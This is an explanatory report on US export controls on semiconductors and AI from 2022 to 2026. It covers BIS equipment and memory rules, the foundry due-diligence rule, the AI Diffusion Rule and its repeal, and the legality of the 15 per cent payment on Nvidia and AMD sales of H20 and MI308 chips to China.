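BIS rewrote its equipment controls the following month in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It abolished the separate entry it had created for machines a year earlier and moved those machines, along with some additional types, into older entries that officials in other countries already used. BIS hoped this would make the controls easier for those officials to follow. It also extended the licence requirement from China to all countries under a US arms embargo.

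The revision also dealt with the problem that had stopped the Commerce Department from restricting ASML's machine. BIS cut the permitted share of American content from 25 per cent to zero for a class of older ASML lithography machines. These are less advanced than the extreme-ultraviolet type, but Chinese factories could still use them to make advanced chips by printing each layer several times. With the threshold at zero, a single American part can bring such a machine under US rules.

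BIS continued to correct the rules. In spring 2024 it explained in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* that companies needed a licence to export parts that would end up in Chinese-made chipmaking machines, even if the first buyer was outside China.

### Memory, and 140 more names, in December 2024

An AI chip needs fast memory as well as a fast processor, and the rules had so far dealt only with processors. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, which BIS released on 2 December 2024, added high-bandwidth memory to the list of controlled goods. Manufacturers stack this memory in layers and place it right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron make nearly all of it, and Chinese makers of AI processors, such as Huawei, needed to buy it abroad.

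The control did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so every H20 that Nvidia sold in China included 96 gigabytes of it.

BIS added 140 entries to the Entity List on the same day. It marked nine of them, and seven existing entries, with a new footnote, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains. BIS also introduced two foreign direct product rules. One covered a short list of the most sensitive machines going anywhere in China, and the other covered almost every other kind of chipmaking machine, but only if it was bound for one of the 16 marked organisations.

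Both rules applied to a machine made abroad with American technology if it contained even one American-made chip, and BIS told exporters to presume that all such machines did. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concluded that the rules affected virtually every chipmaking machine in the world. But BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries whose own controls it considered suitable.

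Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, called the October 2022 rules excellent and credited the 2023 revision with closing major loopholes, but gave the new package no more than a C+. They criticized the long delay before its release, during which Chinese companies had stockpiled equipment, and what they saw as too many concessions to industry.

### The foundry rule, from Biden to Trump

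A deception led to Biden's last addition to the controls. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC, a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, made chips for the Chinese designer Sophgo that turned out to be the processors in Huawei's Ascend 910B. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, later wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of them this way.

A foundry cannot easily prevent this. It makes bare pieces of silicon, called dies, and often sends them to another company for packaging. That company may combine several into one powerful product. Customers can lie about performance, and contracts may forbid the foundry to examine their designs. BIS concluded that it should rely on facts a foundry can check, such as the manufacturing process and the chip's transistor count.

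It published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office. The rule works as follows:

1. If a foundry makes a processor with a process at about the 16-nanometre generation or finer, BIS presumes that it is an upper-tier AI chip, whatever the customer says. The foundry then needs a licence to deliver it, wherever the customer is.
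2. The presumption does not apply if the designer is "approved". BIS named 33 such companies at the start, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm.
3. It also does not apply if the designer is "authorised". These are companies from Taiwan or from a list of friendly countries that agree to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.
4. For other designers, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China, and confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. One of 24 approved packaging companies can give the same confirmation.

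BIS also set the rule to tighten on 13 April 2026, during the next presidency. From then, a company would count as authorised only if it had applied for approval, and that status would end 180 days after it applied.

Foundries had to comply from 31 January 2025, when Trump had been president for eleven days. His administration did not withdraw the rule, but its status became unclear in May, when Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, from which the worldwide licence requirement in the first step came. In a letter covered in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, Moolenaar wrote that foundries had generally kept complying, but that it was no longer certain whether they had to. He suggested that BIS either issue guidance confirming the requirement, or repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and move the requirement to another section of the EAR.

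In November 2026, alongside new controls on the remote use of chips, BIS required a licence for upper-tier chips going anywhere in the world if the designer was neither approved nor authorised. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS also stopped foundries from relying on a transistor count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, in another country that BIS already restricted, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

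The change also affects friendly countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as authorised because Israel is not on the relevant list, and they would face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them.

The Trump administration thus turned a Biden rule into a stricter one. For eighteen months in between, foundries followed a requirement that the government might not have enforced.

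### What else the second Trump administration kept

The White House set out its position on 23 July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its passages on export controls read like a continuation of Biden's policy. The plan describes denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of national security and recommends stricter enforcement, possibly including chip features that would show which country a chip is in. It also proposes new controls on the component systems inside chipmaking machines, because the United States and its allies restricted the main machines but not many of their parts. The plan calls on allies to adopt matching controls and suggests using the foreign direct product rule and tariffs against those that sell China what American companies may not.

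Nine days before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that the government would let it resume selling the H20 to China. The plan did not propose changing the thresholds or the equipment controls, but it did not rule out licensing either.

The administration was stricter about the Korean and Taiwanese factories in China. After October 2022, Biden's officials had given Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year permissions to keep importing American equipment. From October 2023 they made these open-ended through the "validated end-user" programme, which lets a named factory receive controlled goods without individual licences. In late August 2025 BIS announced it would end the arrangement for the Korean companies on 31 December, and TSMC said days later that it would lose its status on the same date. BIS said it intended to grant licences for what the factories needed to keep running, but not for expansion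 or technology upgrades.

At the turn of the year it gave the three companies annual licences for 2026. Their factories kept operating, but the companies now depend on a decision the government can reconsider every year. This tightens the controls and gives a president something to bargain with in talks with South Korea and Taiwan.

The main parts of the controls were still in place in late 2026. The November rule uses the same control-list entries for chips, which still include high-bandwidth memory. BIS kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It also restored the licence requirements for the countries it had added in 2023, which the AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed into its worldwide scheme. Morrison Foerster described the trend since 2022 as a progressive expansion of the controls, "albeit in fits and starts".

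### Texts that stay while the sales change

The regulations lasted, but China's access to chips may have varied, because officials can license exports of chips that the thresholds cover. The second Trump administration let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in 2025 and in January 2026 relaxed the license review policy for the much more powerful H200.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times and calculated that the policy changes proposed around the start of 2026 could reduce it to 3.54 times. The TPP formula gives the same ratios. Nvidia's B300 performs 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 56,000 (14,000 × 4), which is 23.6 times that of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. These figures compare the theoretical peak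 performance of individual chips and do not account for how many China receives.

Weak enforcement can have a similar effect, and it did not begin with Trump. TSMC made the dies that reached Huawei while Biden was president and the October 2022 rule was in force. BIS wrote in January 2025 that its controls had been effective but had "not entirely prevented" diversion to China. Chinese companies could also rent time on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that this appeared to be lawful under the 2023 rule as BIS enforced it at the time.

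The Biden administration also treated its own limits as flexible. It let Nvidia sell the H800 to China for months and the H20 for longer, and it gave foreign-owned factories in China permissions with no end date. Some of what looks like tightening under Trump, such as the H20 licence requirement, closed gaps that Biden's officials had known about.

Still, the surviving rules had practical effects even when officials were lenient. Without the 2022 and 2023 rules, Nvidia could have shipped the H200 to China without US government permission, and the president would have had no permission to sell. The rules also gave later officials a unit, TPP, for setting limits. When BIS restricted the remote use of chips in November 2026, it set the limit at a combined TPP of 12 million for each data centre or linked group of data centres, which is about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule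 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

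## The AI Diffusion Rule: announced, never enforced, repealed in November 2026

The October 2022 controls and their 2023 revision covered China and several dozen other countries. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS extended licensing to the whole world with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy and created the first US export control on AI models. BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and in November 2026 BIS repealed most of it.

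### Why BIS wanted worldwide licensing

In 2022 and 2023 BIS had written mainly about what China might do with AI, but in January 2025 it wrote about "malicious actors" in general. It cited an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could support military operations, cyber attacks and mass surveillance, and could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS wrote that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could, for example, give an amateur laboratory protocols and help with troubleshooting.

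This broader concern brought the rule closer than any other chip control to an AI safety measure.

BIS also expected AI to bring large benefits in areas such as health care, education and food if vetted organisations ran it under secure conditions. It therefore combined the licence requirement with exceptions for buyers it trusted.

### Three groups of countries

BIS sorted buyers by where they were and where their parent companies had their headquarters:

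- **Allies and partners.** These were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company from this group could receive any number of chips within it without a licence, once it had signed a certificate about their use.
- **Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau.** Applications for China and the others still faced a presumption of denial. So did applications for their companies' branches abroad.
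- **All other countries.** This middle group included India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Buyers there needed a licence for large orders, and BIS limited the total for each country.

The exception for allies depended on where a buyer was headquartered as well as where the chips would go, so an Indian company could not use it to buy chips for a data centre in France. Buyers from allied countries also promised in the certificate not to rent their chips to companies from outside the group for training the most advanced models. BIS was thus already trying to control some remote access to chips in January 2025.

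### What the limits meant in chips

BIS (2025) amended the EAR to give each country in the middle group an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. Officials would presume approval of applications until the country reached that total, then deny any further ones. BIS could up to double the allocation if the country's government gave the United States assurances about how it would protect the technology.

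The allocation limited total computing power, so the number of chips a country could buy depended on the TPP of each chip. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a country could buy 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 of them. The same allocation covers only about 14,100 of the newer B300, which has a TPP of 56,000.

| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, for one company in one year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 480 |
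| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 14,100 |
| Country allocation with full government assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 | 28,200 |

The low-volume exception let a company outside the embargoed countries buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS added up all purchases under the same ultimate parent company, so a group could not get a higher limit by ordering through subsidiaries. The seller had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer and give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. The Biden White House said the great majority of chip orders, especially those from universities and medical institutions, were small enough to qualify.

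### Validated data centres

Companies that wanted far more chips could apply to the validated end-user programme, which BIS had opened to data centres in October 2024. The Diffusion Rule split the data-centre part of the programme in two.

A company from the United States or an allied country could apply for universal status, which let it build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries under one authorisation. BIS aimed to decide within 30 days. An approved company had to notify BIS 180 days before it sent chips to a new site. It had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States.

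A company from any other country not under embargo could apply for national status, which covered a single country. The Biden White House put the limit for such a company at the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the ordinary allocation for a whole country. Washington could ask the host government for assurances before BIS approved the application.

Applicants had to certify that they would follow BIS's security guidelines. If one company owned the chips and another ran the data centre, each needed its own authorisation. BIS gave applicants until 15 January 2026 to meet three of the guidelines, which also applied to buildings abroad where companies stored controlled AI models.

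### The control on model weights

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training, so a government that controls only chips can lose much of the benefit if a rival obtains the weights.

BIS created a new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold for its requirement that developers report to the government. Developers needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and companies based outside the allied group faced a presumption of denial. American and allied companies could use an exception if they stored the weights securely and kept them out of embargoed countries.

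An H100 has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that rate, a buyer with 1,700 of them, the yearly limit under the low-volume exception, would need almost two years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A country that put its whole allocation of 50,000 into one cluster would need 23 days. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at their peak, but the allocation alone would not have kept a country from training a model above the threshold.

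BIS exempted models whose developers had published the weights. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained, a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations was also exempt if it was less powerful than the best open model. Any developer, including one in China, could therefore narrow the US control by publishing the weights of a more powerful one.

BIS also claimed authority over some models trained abroad, using the reasoning it had applied to Taiwanese chip factories in 2020. It treated a foreign data centre as a "plant" and the controlled chips inside it as the plant's essential equipment, so the weights produced there, and any version later fine-tuned abroad, were subject to the EAR. BIS told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if a customer from outside the allied group wanted to train a model of this size, and to ask whether the customer planned to take the model abroad.

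### Objections and replies

BIS (2025) received 67 public comments on the rule, but much of the argument took place elsewhere. Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits could push countries towards Chinese AI technology, according to AP's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025). Oracle, which rents out computing power worldwide, had made the same complaint in a blog post shortly before the rule's release. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI.

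Allied governments objected to how the rule grouped countries. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, so the rule would have limited sales to Poland but not to Germany, although both are in the EU's single market. A European Commission spokesman said that EU countries should be able to buy advanced American chips without limits and were "not a security risk".

Republicans took up both complaints. In April 2025 a group of Republican senators urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule. BIS, by then under Trump's appointees, called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hold back American innovation, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

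Biden's officials had answered the complaint about bureaucracy by pointing to the exceptions for allies and small orders. Those exceptions removed much of the paperwork, but companies still had to work out which ones applied and collect certificates from buyers. Some AI companies supported the rule. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted BIS to tighten the low-volume exception because it feared smuggling.

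The argument that the rule would drive buyers to China depended on Chinese companies having enough chips to export. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably deliver most or all of them within China. This suggests that few countries could have switched to Chinese chips in 2025. The argument was stronger over the longer term, because Huawei could expand production and governments might not want to depend on a supplier that had already limited their purchases.

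### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, while Trump was visiting the Middle East, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau would publish a regulation formalising the rescission and issue a replacement rule later. Kessler had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

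A second version of the press release, dated a day earlier, used "initiated" instead of "announced". Commerce later told the GAO that it had only begun to repeal the rule. AP reported that the department "has rescinded" the rule, but its text remained in the EAR. As of June 2026, more than a year later, BIS still had not issued the promised replacement (Holland & Knight, 2026).

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the GAO whether Commerce should have sent the press release to Congress as a rule, according to Pillsbury (2026). Commerce replied that the release was a first step and only told the public how it meant to use its enforcement discretion. The GAO accepted this argument for the planned repeal, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. The GAO rejected it for the non-enforcement order, which already applied to every exporter and was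 not part of any continuing procedure. It also noted that Commerce had predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule, since the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A later administration could in principle have pursued sales made while Kessler's instruction was in force, though the companies could have argued that they had relied on the press release.

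Some lawyers had expected the rule to last. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), published ten days after Trump's inauguration, Gibson Dunn wrote that the policy reasons behind it would "continue to motivate Trump Administration officials". The firm was partly right. On the day BIS gave up the Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance on Huawei's chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and preventing smuggling. But the administration rejected worldwide licensing, even though BIS had justified it on national security grounds and based it on the same statute as the controls Trump kept.

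The rule was probably abandoned because it limited sales to friendly countries, which led both American chipmakers and foreign governments to oppose it. Its timetable also made it easy to drop. BIS had allowed four months before compliance, citing ECRA's requirement that rules be "transparent, predictable, and timely", so the new president could stop it before companies had organised their business around it. The foundry rule of January 2025, which companies had to comply with by the end of that month, remained in place.

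### Doubt over Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company was in a third country. BIS had put this requirement in section 744.23 of the EAR, which covers particular users and uses. In January 2025, BIS moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to section 742.6, making it part of the worldwide licensing scheme (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

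Less powerful AI chips and high-bandwidth memory stayed in the old section. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it did not say whether the requirement it had moved was still in force.

On a broad reading of the May announcement, a Chinese company's subsidiary could buy Nvidia's best chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence but might need one for weaker chips. BIS is very unlikely to have wanted this result. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) said that month that the announcement did not affect the older controls. Other readers were less sure, and BIS did not settle the question for a year.

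On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. The decision not to enforce covered only sales that involved no company from China, Macau or another embargoed country.

NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that Chinese subsidiaries might have been buying chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin for almost a year, though it was unclear how many. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote in a post that Freifeld quoted in the same article that Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale". FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls, took the guidance as a sign that American firms had made illegal sales. None of these accounts gives a figure, and BIS had an interest in presenting the requirement as clear all along.

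BIS did not try to recover the chips. It told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using, storing and servicing the ones they had "until further notice". But it reminded companies how to report their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig read as a possible sign of stricter enforcement. Exporters that had trusted the broad reading of the May 2025 announcement now had to decide whether to report themselves.

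### What the repeal removed, kept and restored

BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule as part of its new rule on remote access to AI chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the press release. BIS wrote there that the old rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA reported. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and National Law Review, it removed:

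- the worldwide licence requirement and the country groups;
- the licence exceptions for allies and for low-volume orders;
- the validated end-user programme for data centres;
- the control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, and the related claim over models trained abroad.

The repeal also removed the data centre programme, which BIS had created in October 2024, three months before the Diffusion Rule. Only the older, general validated end-user programme remains.

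The low-volume limit has no direct successor. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) compares it with the 12 million TPP threshold in the new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies. That threshold is less than half as high, but the comparison is loose because the old limit applied to one company's purchases in a year, while the new one applies to the computing power a data centre makes available to Chinese customers.

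BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule. The first is the manufacturing exception, which lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive controlled chips and technology without a licence in order to develop, make or store chips. Companies using the exception must keep count of the controlled goods that enter and leave each site. It is still useful because BIS now requires licences for five more countries, including Malaysia, where many companies package and test chips.

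The second is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Before 2025, BIS claimed authority over a chip made in Taiwan only if the chip was going to certain countries or to companies based in embargoed ones. It now claims authority wherever the chip goes, even after it is built into a foreign server. A server shipped from Taiwan to France may need no licence, but it is subject to the EAR, and BIS can restrict what happens to it later.

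In place of worldwide licensing, BIS brought back the licence requirement it had adopted in October 2023. It covers countries that BIS lists for national security concerns, missile technology concerns or an arms embargo, except those on its lists of close partners. BIS presumes it will deny applications for embargoed countries and Macau, although it reviews some less powerful chips for China case by case. It presumes it will approve applications for the other listed countries. A July 2026 rule gives the United Arab Emirates separate, more favourable terms, and exporters can supply certain preapproved buyers there without a licence, according to Holland & Knight.

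## The H20 chip and the 15 per cent payment, April to December 2025

The Trump administration tightened the controls on China five weeks before it gave up the AI Diffusion Rule. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 there, although Nvidia had designed the chip to stay just under the 2023 limits. In August Trump agreed to let Nvidia and its American rival AMD resume such chip sales to China if they gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue.

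### Why officials worried about the H20

Nvidia (2025) told investors that the April requirement applied to the H20 and to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast a chip reads data from its own memory), its link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 limits are based on neither measure. BIS left those limits unchanged and instead wrote to Nvidia directly.

Officials told Nvidia they were concerned that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer or diverted to one. The H20's fast links to other chips make it suitable for large clusters. On 14 April officials said the licence requirement would last for "the indefinite future".

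The H20 is also good at running finished models, which engineers call inference. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and then do arithmetic with them. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, and is answering a single user:

- The H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second, so fetching 70 gigabytes of weights takes about 17.5 milliseconds.
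- Each weight needs about two operations, or 140 billion in all. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second (its TPP of 2,368 divided by 8), so the arithmetic takes about half a millisecond.

The H20 spends nearly all of its time waiting for data from memory. The H100 computes much faster, but it reads only about 3.35 terabytes a second and would need about 21 milliseconds to fetch the same weights. In practice, operators fetch the weights once and use them for many users, which restores much of the H100's advantage. Training depends far more on arithmetic speed, where the H20 is much weaker.

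Customers increasingly wanted chips for inference, which the H20 did well. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in May, chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors that AI work had shifted strongly towards inference.

### From a $4.5 billion charge to a deal

Nvidia announced the licence requirement on 15 April and expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Nvidia's shares fell 6 per cent and that the Commerce Department confirmed AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, also needed a licence.

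Nvidia's charge was $4.5 billion. The company reported in May that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter, had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. AMD (2026) reported a charge of $800 million.

In the quarter to 27 July, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, so at least one buyer with access to better chips evidently found the H20 useful. The analyst Richard Windsor had doubted that Nvidia could sell the chip outside China, because of its low computing speed, according to Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs*.

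Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government would let it resume sales to China. According to Fortune (2025), Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CNBC that month that the decision was part of a trade agreement. The administration exchanged several other measures with China that year. It had therefore promised the licences for trade policy reasons before anyone publicly mentioned a payment.

Officials began reviewing applications in late July. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that a "breakthrough" at a meeting between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the Commerce Department to lift the ban. On 10 August Fortune reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay 15 per cent of their Chinese revenue from the H20 and the MI308 to secure the licences.

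Trump confirmed the Nvidia arrangement the next day. He had asked for 20 per cent and settled for 15 in what he called "a little deal", according to Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*. An Nvidia spokesperson would not confirm the figure to NPR. Some career staff at BIS, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the news, one official said in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025).

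The investment research firm Bernstein expected Nvidia to sell more than $15 billion of H20s in China by the end of the year and AMD to sell $800 million of its own chips, according to PYMNTS. A 15 per cent share of those sales would have come to about $2.4 billion. The administration had no established procedure for collecting the money and did not explain how it would spend it.

### What the companies sold, and whether they paid

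By late August some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. According to AlphaStreet, Kress told investors that the government had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 per cent of the revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it. She thought Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if it could resolve the "geopolitical issues", but she left the chip out of the company's forecast.

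Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s under the licences by 26 October. In its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for that quarter, the company reported that officials now expected "15% or more" of the revenue from licensed sales of its products, whereas in August it had described the demand as limited to the H20. There was still no regulation requiring the payment.

Sales under the licences had reached only about $60 million when Nvidia closed its books in January 2026. A 15 per cent share would be $9 million, compared with Nvidia's revenue of $57 billion in the October quarter alone. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) again described the payment as something officials expected. Its description of the licences and sales did not mention that Nvidia had paid anything.

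AMD sold more, reporting about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, had said at a conference on 4 December that the company had licences for some MI308 chips and was prepared to pay the 15 per cent if it shipped them (BNN Bloomberg, *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax*, 2025). A week later she met China's ambassador in Washington (MLex, *AMD CEO meets China's ambassador after winning US approval*, 2025).

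| | Nvidia (H20) | AMD (MI308) |
|---|---|---|
| Charge after the April requirement | $4.5 billion | $800 million |
| Bernstein's August forecast of sales in China to the end of 2025 | more than $15 billion | $800 million |
| Reported sales to China after the August deal | about $60 million, to January 2026 | about $390 million, October to December 2025 |
| 15 per cent of those sales | $9 million | $58.5 million |

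It is not clear whether AMD paid its share. AMD's 2025 annual filing still treated a possible government claim to 15 per cent of the revenue as an uncertainty, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks companies' exposure to policy. This suggests the two sides had not settled the matter, even though AMD had made the sales and Su had said publicly that it would pay. If both companies had paid in full, the government would have received less than $70 million on these sales.

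The accounts also help explain why the companies accepted the deal. They had already written off much of their inventory, so most of the revenue from selling it was profit, even after a 15 per cent payment. AMD reversed about $360 million of earlier charges when it sold its $390 million of chips.

### How the Chinese government discouraged buyers

Nvidia sold few H20s mainly because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them. Nvidia described most of the government's methods in its annual report.

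After members of Congress proposed requiring American chips to include built-in features to stop smuggling, Chinese officials publicly asked whether the H20 contained hidden vulnerabilities. State media warned of "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies, according to Maginative. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any, but Maginative reported that the questions put customers off. The proposal had thus given the Chinese government an argument against buying the chips legally.

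On 15 September, China's antitrust regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them degraded products. Nvidia had done so to comply with US export controls, but it had promised to treat Chinese customers fairly when China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Complying with the US controls could therefore expose Nvidia to penalties in China.

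A Chinese agency also endorsed new data-centre chip standards that measure computing performance relative to electricity use and to memory bandwidth. The H20 has little computing power but high memory bandwidth, so it could score badly. Nvidia warned that officials could apply the standards in a way that kept its products out of China even if the United States relaxed its controls.

Nvidia concluded that it could not make a competitive data-centre chip for China that both governments would approve. AMD's sales show that the Chinese government discouraged American AI chips but did not ban them completely. But those sales were less than a tenth of what Nvidia had sold in the few weeks before the April requirement.

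### Is the payment legal?

The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." According to a recent decision published on FindLaw, southern delegates to the Constitutional Convention wanted the clause because they feared that a Congress controlled by the North would raise too much of its revenue from southern exports.

The case concerned a federal charge on exported crude oil that helped to finance a fund for cleaning up spills. Trafigura, a commodities trader, had paid more than $4 million under the charge. It sued after the Internal Revenue Service refused a refund, according to Chamberlain Hrdlicka, the law firm that represented it. The government argued that the charge was a "user fee" in return for a limit on exporters' liability for spills. Weaver's *District Court Finds Oil Spill Liability Tax on Exports Unconstitutional*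 explains that the Supreme Court allows legitimate user fees on exports.

Trafigura won in the district court and on appeal. The appeal decision does not bind later courts, The Texas Lawbook reported, because only one judge, James Ho, explained why the charge was unconstitutional. A second judge agreed with the result without giving reasons, and a third dissented.

The Nvidia payment would be harder to defend as a user fee than the oil charge. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a federal harbour charge on exports because the government based it on the value of the cargo, which did not match exporters' use of the ports. A 15 per cent share of revenue likewise depends on the price of the chips, not on the cost of handling a licence application.

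The administration would have better arguments, including that the chips may never be "exported from any State", since factories in Taiwan make them and Nvidia distributes many of its products from Hong Kong. The companies would have to persuade a court that the clause protects goods that BIS regulates as American exports, even if they never passed through an American port.

The administration could also argue that the payment is voluntary, and therefore not a tax, because Nvidia and AMD were free to refuse and go without licences, as they had done since April. But the companies had no other lawful way to make the sales. If the government could avoid the Export Clause by withholding a licence until the exporter agreed to pay, the clause would protect no exporter whose goods need a licence. Courts have often stopped the government from making people give up a constitutional right in exchange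 for a benefit, but it is uncertain whether they would apply that principle here.

ECRA also bans fees "in connection with" a licence application. The ban seems to cover the 15 per cent payment, because the companies reportedly agreed to pay in order to get the licences, though the administration might answer that it was charging for the sales that followed and not for the application. This objection applies whether or not the chips left from an American state. NPR's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025) noted that it was unclear what authority Trump had relied on, or whether the payment counted as a tax.

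Even a strong legal challenge needs a plaintiff who has suffered a concrete injury, which usually rules out ordinary taxpayers and members of Congress. A company that had paid would qualify and, like Trafigura, could ask for a refund and sue if the government refused. But Nvidia and AMD would be suing the department that decides their licences, over a small part of their revenue. They might also struggle to recover money they had paid without protest.

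Nvidia warned in its August 2025 filing that a government request for a share of its revenue could lead to litigation, according to a passage quoted in Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall*. Shareholders, for example, might object if the company gave away money it did not legally owe.

The administration also made the arrangement harder to challenge by leaving it unwritten, because there was no regulation for a court to review and no official demand for an exporter to contest. For the more powerful H200, it later chose a 25 per cent US import tariff instead.

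### Whether sales keep China dependent

Huang and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Programmers write software for a particular family of chips and find it hard to switch, so Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing for them. In Huang and Sacks's view, cutting off sales would push these companies to Huawei, and their money would pay for its next generation of chips and eventually help it compete with American companies everywhere. Maginative quoted Lutnick as saying the United States should sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack".

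Supporters of this view could point to Huang's statement that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent. Huang had an obvious commercial interest, and his figure does not separate the effect of American controls from that of China's long-standing policy of promoting its own chipmakers. Still, cutting off sales seems unlikely to have slowed the shift.

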